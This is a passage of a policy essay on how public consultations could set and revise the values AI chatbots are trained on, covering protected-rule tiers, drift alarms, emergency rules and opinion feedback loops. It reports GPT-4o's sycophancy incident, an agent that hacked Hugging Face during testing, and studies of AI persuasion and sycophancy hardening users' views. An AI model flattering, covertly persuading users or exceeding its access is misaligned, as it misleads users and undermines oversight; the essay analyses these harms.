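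The objection is sound, but it doesn't settle who writes the list of protected rules. A company could put anything commercially awkward on it. OpenAI already has tiers of a sort. Its Model Spec ranks instructions by authority and puts platform-level rules, which users and outside developers cannot override, near the top. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change higher-ranked rules, "especially at the platform-level". It also distinguishes proposals that clarify a principle from those that would change one.

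Tiers are a sensible idea, but this version only describes how likely rules are to change. It doesn't specify how much public support would be enough to change a platform-level rule, or whether any amount would. The ranking is also meant for a different purpose, deciding whose instruction takes priority in a conversation. A rule can rank high for legal or technical reasons without protecting anyone's basic rights, and some high-ranking rules may cover ordinary choices that the public could well make.

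A public scheme would need tiers based on what is at stake. Matters of style and balance, including the note on political essays, could follow a confirmed majority. Rules on privacy or dangerous information would also need an assembly, with expert advice on the consequences. A short list of protections for minorities would stay outside the rounds, and only a separate, much slower procedure could amend it. The first assembly should draw up this list, because a company that wrote it would again be setting the first target, this time where it is hardest to change. Later assemblies should be able to review the list, perhaps every third round, with a higher bar for removing a protection than for adding one. This favours the status quo, but openly and only for rules whose removal would harm people who can be outvoted.

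### Deliberation as a filter

Smoothing treats every ten-point jump alike, but members of a citizens' assembly can ask what caused it. After a scandal, they might reject the change if they learn that the scandal involved one badly configured chatbot, but accept it if they learn that the same thing is likely to happen at every election from now on. So in principle, deliberation can let a justified change through at once and stop a panic in the same round, which smoothing can't do for any value of α.

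It is unclear how well it does this in practice. The America in One Room study shows that a weekend of discussion can change opinion substantially, but it did not test whether people who deliberate soon after a shock reach the same conclusions as people who deliberate after it has faded. Assembly members arrive influenced by the public mood, and the people who write their briefings have read the same news. OpenAI says that better methods would give participants more time to deliberate, but more time does not guarantee steadier answers. In the kidney study, people who took longer over a choice were somewhat more likely to contradict themselves, perhaps because the choices were hard.

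Organisers could test whether deliberation filters out the mood that follows a shock. They would randomly assign half the recruits to deliberate within a month of the shock and the other half six months after it, using the same briefing. If the halves arrive with different opinions and leave with similar ones, deliberation is removing the mood. If they leave as far apart as they arrived, deliberation isn't removing it, and the assembly's vote needs confirming as much as a survey result does. The groups would have to be large, because two assemblies of 100 can easily differ by ten percentage points by chance.

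Until someone runs that test, the two methods work best in sequence. A panel survey detects the swing, and a second survey checks whether it has lasted. If it has, and the question calls for an assembly, the members meet once the worst of the alarm is over and decide by simple majority. Their decision should stand even if their own views later drift back. Surveying twice guards against reacting to a bad month, as smoothing does, without weakening the assembly's decision.

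## Revising before the next scheduled round

A developer can reasonably wait for a second survey when public opinion swings, but it has to act within days when a chatbot starts encouraging people's delusions or a new law makes something the chatbot does illegal. Sometimes the developer has to change the target values before the next round, which is an *off-cycle revision*. In other cases the target values are sound but the model has departed from them, so the developer can fix the model without consulting the public.

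### A repair without a consultation

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

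The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, so nobody had to decide again what the model should value. The problem arose in training, where OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its pre-release tests did not measure flattery, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

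A user who gives a compliment a thumbs-up is reacting to one answer, and hasn't considered whether a chatbot with 500 million weekly users should flatter all of them. OpenAI therefore didn't overrule a user vote for flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that the company relied too heavily on short-term feedback, and says it is exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. Still, OpenAI alone decided that the written rule outranked the ratings. That decision was easy here, but a developer with the same freedom on political essays could cite the rule or the ratings, whichever suited it.

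A compliance test such as Guo and Wolfe's helps show whether a problem lies in the model or in the rule. If the model breaks a rule, the developer should repair the model. If the model follows the rule and people still object, the rule may need to change. The hard cases are vague rules that permit both the behaviour people object to and the behaviour they want, because staff who clarify such a rule are making policy.

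### Six reasons to act early

| Trigger | Evidence that would count | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | Several panel surveys that differ from the target in the same direction | Consult again on the clauses concerned |
| New capability or use | Tests or usage data outside what the organisers described to participants | Set a temporary rule, then consult |
| Serious incident | Logs or repeatable tests that trace the harm to the model | Repair the model if it broke its rules; consult if it followed them |
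| Change of law | The text of the law | Comply at once; consult on any choice the law leaves open |
| Flaw in the last round | An error large enough to have changed the result | Recount if the answers are sound; otherwise ask again |
| Public petition | Verified signatures above a published number | Survey people on whether to reopen the clause |

Incidents cause the most confusion because they can happen whether or not the model followed the rule. When one-sided essays spread widely during an election campaign, the developer should fix the model if the rule called for a note of opposing arguments and the model left it out. But if the model left out the note because 58 per cent of participants had chosen essays without one, it did what the public asked, and the developer should find out whether people still want that.

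There may be no rule yet for a new capability. In September 2025, after releasing an agent that could act on users' behalf, OpenAI added principles telling its models to stay within an agreed scope, prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. Participants in Stanford's forum two months later wanted something similar. But a company can't count on guessing right every time, so organisers should put such a rule to the public once they can explain the capability properly.

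A law in one country is a poor reason to change the training target everywhere. Such a law also rarely settles every question about how a model should behave. If it required a notice on political material, for example, people could still disagree about whether a chatbot should also add opposing arguments.

Some flaws in a round are clerical and can be fixed without consulting people again. For example, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025 contains a 58 per cent figure that appears to be misplaced, and anyone with the original answers could have corrected it within minutes. But if the organisers had swayed the answers by showing everyone the same essay first, they would have to put the question to a new sample.

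Petitions are the weakest evidence of what the public wants, because signatures show only that some people care a great deal. The 100,000 signatures that Frazier would require for a public submission to his Council are less than 0.04 per cent of American adults. That many signatures might justify a short survey on whether to reopen a clause, but not changing it.

### Reviews that follow events

OpenAI says it updates its Model Spec mostly in response to public feedback, problems that staff notice during development and testing, changes in company policy, and new capabilities or products. These triggers are events rather than scheduled dates. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced another on 29 October 2026. The gaps between updates range from about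 six weeks to eight months. At the average pace of these updates, staff would revise the document about seven times between public rounds held every two years.

Some of these revisions are small clarifications, but others settle questions on which people disagree. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its top tier of rules, now called "root", discouraging language that could leave users isolated or emotionally reliant on a chatbot. The rule may well be wise, but how attached an adult should become to a chatbot is a question of values, and the release notes mention public consultation only for the September update.

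The October 2026 update reorganised the whole document around five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to decide for themselves. It also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it made the changes because its models are becoming more capable and taking more consequential actions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the update followed growing scrutiny after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Outsiders cannot tell how much that incident contributed, but they would at least have a claim to check if OpenAI had to name what prompted each change.

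Reorganisation also makes it harder to see what has happened to the public's amendments. OpenAI publishes successive versions of the Spec in an open repository, so a patient reader can trace a clause from one version to the next. Participants in a later round should not have to do this, so the developer's account of the previous round should show the original and current wording of each clause the public amended.

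Frazier's Council would place the decision to revise early outside the company. If new capabilities made a constitution inadequate before its two years were up, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could reconvene the Council and suggest sample amendments. The process could be quick because the members would already know the subject.

However, the arrangement gives the Center a lot of influence. It would identify the problem, call the meeting and suggest the solution, and members short of time would probably start from its draft. Inviting a second organisation to propose an alternative would help. Frazier also gives new capabilities as an example of grounds for an early review but lists no others, so the Center could interpret its power broadly or hardly use it.

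### An alarm for slow shifts

New laws and serious incidents are hard to miss. A slow shift in opinion is easier to overlook because no single survey looks alarming. Factories have a similar problem when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment, and engineers detect it with a running total called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In its downward form,

$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+d_n-k)$$

Here dₙ is the number of points by which reading n falls below the target, k is the change the organisers will tolerate, and S is the running total, which starts at 0. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. A second total tracks readings above the target in the same way. Subtracting k keeps the total near zero while nothing has changed, and resetting negative totals to zero stops a long quiet period from cancelling out new evidence (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*).

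Suppose the target for the plain essay is 58 per cent and the organisers survey 1,000 people every two months. The standard error of each reading is about 1.6 points. They set k at half the standard error, 0.8 points, and h at four times the standard error, 6.4 points. The first six readings are 59, 56, 55, 57, 55 and 55 per cent. The total after each reading is 0, 1.2, 3.4, 3.6, 5.8 and 8.0, and the last of these exceeds h and sets off the alarm. No single reading is far enough from 58 to be statistically significant. Bourazas estimates the start of a shift as the first reading after the total last stood at zero. Here that is the second reading, so the organisers should look at what happened in the two months before it.

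The average time to an alarm depends on the size of the shift. Knoth, in *xcusum.arl*, a manual page for statistical software, reproduces figures that Lucas and Crosier published in 1982 for these settings. With one reading every two months, and opinion fairly evenly split, they work out as follows:

| Lasting shift in opinion | Average readings until an alarm | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 168 | 28 years |
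| 0.8 points | 26.6 | 4.4 years |
| 1.6 points | 8.4 | 17 months |
| 2.4 points | 4.75 | 9.5 months |
| 3.2 points | 3.3 | 7 months |
| 4.7 points | 2.2 | 4.4 months |

If full rounds are two years apart and a shift begins at a random time, the next round is a year away on average. The alarm is faster than the scheduled round for shifts of more than about two points and slower for smaller ones. With yearly rounds, the average wait is six months, and the alarm is faster only for shifts of more than about three points.

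After an alarm, the organisers still have to run a consultation. If that takes six months, they will have a new answer over ten months after a shift of 4.7 points. That is barely quicker than the average wait for a two-yearly round, which they would have prepared in advance. An alarm is most useful soon after a round, when the next one is far off. If it comes in the last six months before a round, the organisers might as well wait for that round.

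An alarm doesn't prove that a shift will last, because a single reading more than 7.2 points below the target is enough to trigger it. A fall from 58 to 47 per cent would trigger it immediately. As with any swing, another survey should confirm the shift before anyone reopens a clause.

The published figures also hold only if the organisers know the starting level exactly. If the last round overstated support by 1.6 points, the alarm would sound after 17 months on average even though nobody had changed their mind. The target would be wrong, but the organisers would be mistaken to report drift. They can find such errors sooner by starting the total halfway to the threshold after each round. According to Knoth's figures, this cuts the average wait for an alarm from 8.4 readings to 5.3, but false alarms become slightly more frequent, coming every 149 readings instead of every 168.

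False alarms become much more common when successive readings are correlated. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided alarm designed to sound falsely once in 200 readings does so once in 38 when the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.5. With a survey every two months, that means a false alarm every six years instead of every 33. Returning panel members and moods that last for months would both create such correlation. Organisers can reduce the problem by modelling how each survey's result usually depends on the one before, then applying the running total to the model's prediction errors.

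Watching many questions has a similar effect. If 20 questions each produce a false alarm every 28 years, one of them will do so about every 17 months. Raising the threshold from 4 to about 5.1 standard errors stretches this to roughly four years. By a formula that Bourazas gives, a shift of 1.6 points would then take about 21 months to detect instead of 17. (These are averages, and many false alarms come sooner. In an example from the software company SigmaXL, the average is about 370 readings but the median is only 255.)

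The tolerance k should also reflect how large a shift would matter. Bourazas recommends setting it at half the shift the organisers want to detect. If a change of less than five points would never justify retraining, k should be 2.5 points, whatever the standard error is.

### Who can call an early review

A developer that can declare an emergency can also use that power to override a public consultation. After a result it dislikes, it could announce that its latest model has changed the situation and write a new rule. New models arrive every few months, so it would always have one to cite. Campaigners who lost the last vote can also try to reopen the question by gathering signatures online and demanding another vote. If they keep trying, they may eventually win when opinion happens to be on their side. OpenAI says it wants its Spec to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target",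 and any public scheme would need to do the same.

Published criteria help with both problems, but someone has to decide whether an event meets them. That should be an independent convenor with its own budget and a duty to give a reasoned answer within, say, two weeks. The developer, the petitioners and the people who run the panel surveys could all apply to it. A convenor might become too close to the developer or too cautious to reopen anything, so each assembly should review the convenor's decisions and be able to replace it.

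The developer should not need permission to withdraw a model or return to a version trained on the last approved target. People could be harmed while it waited, and neither step introduces a value that the public hasn't considered. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, and a convenor's review would only have delayed that decision.

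Returning to an old version won't help if that version breaks a new law, or if the trouble comes from how people now use the model. The developer may then need a new temporary rule, which a small panel could accept or reject within a couple of weeks. If the panel had 200 members chosen at random, a rule that 60 per cent of the public supports would win a majority more than 99 times in 100, and a rule with 55 per cent support would win about nine times in ten. This is accurate enough for a rule that will soon expire, but too rough for setting a percentage as a training target.

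The organisers could recruit the rapid panel from people whose term on the measurement panel has just ended. These people are easy to reach, and reading a briefing can't affect the regular surveys because they no longer answer them. They have more experience of such questions than the general public, but this drawback is acceptable for a temporary decision.

Petitions need a limit too. One option is to allow only one survey on reopening each clause between scheduled rounds, and to close the matter if most people say no. But supporters of the existing clause could organise a petition themselves when they expected to win, and so block a later challenge. The convenor should therefore be able to allow a second survey if the panel alarm sounds or substantial new evidence emerges.

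### Temporary rules that lapse

Even a justified emergency rule should expire unless the public confirms it. None of the updates in OpenAI's release notes carries an expiry date, but emergency laws often do. Under the US Controlled Substances Act, the Attorney General can ban a new drug for two years to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban can run for up to one more year while the government completes the full procedure for a permanent one. If the procedure isn't finished by then, the ban lapses.

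Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also requires a second body, Parliament, to approve emergency regulations. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers avoided these limits during the Covid-19 pandemic by imposing lockdowns under a public health law with looser checks. A developer with two ways to make the same change would probably also choose the one with looser checks, for instance by calling a new rule a clarification. The convenor should therefore see every change to a clause that came from the public, however the developer describes it.

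Expiry dates mean little if the person who declared the emergency can renew it. Under America's National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have extended Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. In an AI scheme, the temporary rule should last until the results of the next round. If that round fails or comes late, the rapid panel could extend the rule once, but the developer could neither extend it nor reissue it under a new name.

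A rule can also keep affecting the model after it lapses, because reversing the training may not erase all its effects. Where possible, the developer should make temporary changes through the system prompt, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night, because an instruction there can be deleted completely. Users may get around an instruction more easily than trained behaviour, so the most dangerous requests will still need emergency training. The developer should keep a copy of the model from before that training and return to it if the public rejects the rule.

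The confirming vote has to be fair to the old rule. By the next round, people may have lived with the temporary rule for a year and come to think of it as normal. If the model has been adding opposing arguments to every political essay since an election scare, the organisers should show participants essays with and without them, and not say which kind is current. They should also report what happened while the rule was in force, including how many users asked for those arguments to be removed. If fewer than half of participants choose the temporary rule, the old one should return, even if the developer has grown used to the temporary one.

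## When AI systems shape the opinions they are trained on

People can get used to any value that developers train into a widely used model, not only to a temporary rule. Between consultations, people talk to the model, and some move toward its values. They give their changed opinions in the next consultation, and developers then train the new model on answers that the old one partly shaped.

### How an error fades or persists

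A simple equation illustrates the loop:

$$\text{next opinion}=(1-\beta)\,u+\beta\,m$$

Here u is the share of people who would support something if the model had no influence, m is the share that developers trained into the model, and β, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the model's influence. Suppose 58 per cent of the public would favour the plain one-sided essay without the model's influence, but an unlucky sample led the developer to train the model toward 63 per cent. If β is 0.3, support in the next round will be 59.5 per cent. If the developer then trains the model toward that figure, support in the following round will be 58.45 per cent. The error shrinks from 5 points to 1.5 and then to 0.45. If β is 0.9, the error will still be 4.5 points in the next round and 4.05 in the one after.

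The same influence also hides real changes in opinion. Suppose support would have fallen from 58 to 47 per cent without the model. If β is 0.3, support in the next round is 50.3 per cent, so the plain essay keeps its majority for one more round. If β is 0.9, support is 56.9 per cent. Even with 2,000 people in each round, the organisers could not distinguish that drop from chance, and with rounds every two years, the plain essay would keep its majority for about 26 years.

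This has the same effect as partial adjustment with α = 1 − β, except that nobody chose it. If a developer also smooths its results, the two delays combine. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.3, the target moves only 35 per cent of the way toward u in each round.

A recurring mistake persists. If training leaves the model 5 points too high every time, perhaps because the same group is always missing from the sample, the error settles at about 7 points in the model and 2 in public opinion when β is 0.3. When β is 0.5, it settles at 10 and 5.

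### Evidence that AI changes opinions

Nobody has measured β for a chatbot and a whole population, but experiments have measured how much AI influences individuals. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people in the United States wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model that had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those who used the assistant that argued in favour said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. If the assistant counts as 100 per cent in favour, β was about 0.15 after one short task. Even among people whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

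*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar shift in two later experiments with 2,582 people. The experiments covered topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Newer models can persuade people more effectively than human experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly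 and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had been coached. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

The researchers questioned 2,782 of these people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation would therefore have little effect on people's answers in a consultation round held two years later.

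AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by over ten percentage points. The effects on behaviour were unrelated to the effects on attitudes. If a petition can reopen a clause between consultation rounds, a chatbot might persuade many people to sign it without changing many of their opinions.

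In all these experiments, the models were told to push a position. Most chatbots aren't, but they may still influence people. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI summaries of history subtly shifted readers' opinions, even when the facts were accurate and the questions neutral.

### Tests of the whole loop

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the closest laboratory test. The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An AI trained on their answers labelled sets "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. A new group then did the task and saw the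 AI's answer after giving their own. They answered "more sad" 50 per cent of the time before the AI was introduced and 56 per cent afterwards, reaching 61 per cent by the last block of trials. When other people's answers replaced the AI's, the bias did not grow.

On average, the new group moved about two-fifths of the way toward the AI's answers, and by the end about three-quarters of the way. But they had good reason to defer because they had seen the faces only very briefly, and few people would defer so easily on a question like the death penalty.

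The AI's exaggeration of the original bias is more relevant to a public scheme. The exaggeration came from noise in the answers. When Glickman and Sharot trained the AI on accurate labels with a three-point bias, the bias stayed at three points, but when they used random labels with the same bias, the AI answered "more sad" every time.

A developer does something similar by training on the majority answer. If 58 per cent prefer the plain essay and the model always writes it, m is 100. With β at 0.3, support rises to 70.6 per cent in the next round, though nobody has offered a new argument. The plain essay would then keep its majority until underlying support fell below 29 per cent. Training on the percentage avoids this problem, though it has other drawbacks.

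Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that the loop can do worse than preserve errors. In their mathematical model, people estimate some unknown quantity from their own observations and from an AI that has learned from everyone's beliefs. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice and grow too confident, and the AI learns from that confidence. With N − 1 people and one AI, the group settles on a false belief if

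$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

where λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. In the simpler equation above, errors shrink because β stays fixed. Here, people's own observations count for less and less as their confidence grows, so in effect β rises toward 1.

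The condition looks easy to meet, but Qiu and colleagues' model leaves out conversations between people. They also acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows, and that fact-checking counters the effect. Their model is about facts, whereas a question about one-sided essays has no true answer. The double counting still applies, because a developer who treats each round as fresh evidence may be counting opinions that its own AI model shaped.

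Their other evidence is mixed. In a simulation, 100 AI agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that could see all their beliefs, and they converged on extreme views about all four topics. The researchers also analysed 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. Variety turned downward at all three model updates they could examine. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety suggested a loss after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

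Less variety in what people ask about does not show that they have adopted the model's opinions, because they may be using a new version for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want randomised trials.

### Feeling more certain

A chatbot may also harden people's existing opinions, an effect the equation leaves out. In its review of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 47 per cent of Global Dialogues participants said chatbots made them feel more certain about their beliefs. The project's summary of the year's results gives 44.5 per cent, with 4.8 per cent feeling less certain.

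These answers do not show that chatbots caused the certainty. People can't know how certain they would have been without a chatbot, and those who are already becoming surer of something may ask one to confirm it.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. The researchers asked participants how certain they were of their political views, then randomly assigned them to different chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. They concluded that people's preference for agreeable chatbots risks making them overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that a single conversation with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict.

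So agreeable chatbots can probably make people more certain, although this doesn't confirm the 47 per cent figure. Organisers might then mistake answers that stay stable from round to round for settled values, when the chatbots had only repeated people's first reactions back to them.

### What short experiments leave open

Paid participants in a study read a chatbot's arguments on a subject the researchers chose, but at home they might skip the answer, check it elsewhere or never raise the subject. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* reports that political chatbots have a limited effect because it is hard to get people to engage with them. However, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll which found that 39 per cent of Americans had used AI to understand politics, including those who did so only rarely.

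Estimates of the effect of years of use, extrapolated from one conversation, vary widely with the assumptions. Suppose an effect of 12.9 points fades steadily to 1.9 over ten months. If repeated conversations add nothing, the lasting effect is about 2 points. If the effects of monthly conversations add up, the total exceeds 70 points, which is absurd. The actual effect must depend on how quickly people stop responding to arguments they have heard before, and on what they hear from friends and read in newspapers in the meantime.

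*Talk2AI* (2026) presents a dataset of 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI in four waves. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment on whether ordinary chatbot use changes political attitudes, which it says nobody has yet tested adequately. The experiment would not measure people's views on how a chatbot should behave. Those views could be easier to shift, because the chatbot people use is their main example.

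### A developer's hand on the consultation

A developer that runs its own consultation could also influence the answers deliberately. It could leave out a question likely to produce an awkward result. A briefing on political essays could contain only true statements and still skew the answers, for example by reporting how many users found the added note annoying but not how many readers had mistaken a one-sided essay for a balanced one.

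Developers could also influence discussions through AI facilitators, which can choose whom to prompt and how to summarise what people said. Global Dialogues already uses AI to facilitate discussions, and the Collective Intelligence Project lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among its partners. There is no sign that any of them has slanted a discussion, but no published study appears to have measured how much a developer could slant one.

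Even an accidental slant would matter more with AI facilitators than with human ones. Suppose a facilitator typically sways a group by five points in either direction. With 100 groups and 100 human facilitators, most of these errors cancel out, and the result is off by about half a point. If a single model runs all 100 groups, it may sway them all the same way, leaving the result off by five points.

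Participants may also ask a chatbot about the topic between sessions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could favour one side in public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a consultation, the model under review could give participants extra briefing material that the organisers never see.

### Measuring and limiting the influence

Comparing heavy and light users of chatbots is the cheapest way to look for influence, but it can mislead. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. The assigned conditions made no overall difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse psychological and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.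 A panel survey could improve on a one-time comparison by tracking how each group's opinions changed, but heavy users' opinions might have changed differently even without the chatbot.

Random assignment solves that problem. With users' consent, a developer could give one group a version that writes plain political essays and another a version that adds opposing arguments. After six months, independent researchers would ask both groups which style they prefer. An 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference would require about 4,400 people per group, which is easy for a company with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outsiders could run similar trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

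Such a trial misses influence that passes from person to person, because the two groups read the same news and talk to each other. It would therefore tend to underestimate β for society as a whole. A developer could also withhold an unwelcome result, so the researchers should register the design publicly and have the right to publish the results.

With an estimate of β, organisers could work backwards to what people would have thought without the model:

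$$u=\frac{\text{result}-\beta m}{1-\beta}$$

The estimate of u depends heavily on β. If the round gives 50.3 per cent and the model's value is 58, u is 49.4 when β is 0.1, 47 when it is 0.3 and 42.6 when it is 0.5. More importantly, nobody holds the opinion u. Someone who changed their mind after hearing a good argument from a chatbot is entitled to have the new opinion count, and a developer that subtracted that change would be overruling the public. It is better to treat a high β as a reason to send the question to an assembly with independent briefings.

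A warning may help participants resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning shown just before people talked to a persuasive model. But a warning given on the day of a consultation comes too late to protect participants during years of earlier conversations with AI models.

Independent organisers should write the questions and briefings and control any AI facilitator. They could randomly assign some groups to human facilitators and others to models from different developers. If the groups led by one model reached different conclusions from the rest, that would suggest the model had a slant. Comparing the model-led groups with the human-led ones could reveal a slant that all the models shared. Participants could still consult a chatbot at home.

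Organisers also need to know how models have been answering people's questions. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, which sends language models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 appeared to refuse more requests about abortion, then returned to normal a week later. The weekly results cannot explain the change, but without them outsiders might not have noticed it.

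Publishing the raw answers would let outsiders check the organisers' summaries, but it would not reveal questions that nobody asked or influence on participants before the round. Releasing full transcripts is also risky because they often contain personal details and could help others train persuasive models. For these reasons, Hackenburg and colleagues published their data but only 24 example conversations. Organisers could publish the coded answers, briefings and facilitator instructions, and let vetted researchers read the rest.

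### Books, schools and newspapers

Other institutions shape values too. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies deliberately cultivate some preferences, for example through civic education and public health campaigns. Elected governments create a similar loop when they run the schools that educate their future voters, and few people think this invalidates elections. Chatbots can also increase people's political knowledge, about as much as searching the internet does (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025).

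AI's influence on opinion therefore does not by itself discredit a consultation, and its scale is still uncertain. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which a conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement. But campaigns can show people the same advertisement many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness. Metaxa and Engler cite an estimate that people spend 2.9 per cent of their time online using language models.

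A more important difference is that chatbot conversations are private. Critics can read a newspaper's editorial and answer it in public, but they may never see what a chatbot tells a user.

Ownership matters most when the company also relies on the public's answers for its authority. Newspapers sway their readers too, but they don't normally survey them afterwards and treat the result as a mandate, as a developer in this scheme would. Governments also influence the voters who authorise them, but opposition parties can challenge what schools teach, and voters can remove the government. Users can switch to another chatbot but cannot replace the company's management.

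Competition limits the problem for now, because models with different values influence people's opinions in different ways. A successful public scheme could weaken that protection if it led every developer to train on the same target. Every chatbot would then move public opinion toward the results of the previous consultation. Frazier's Council would approve several targets, which would keep some of the variety unless developers all chose the same one.
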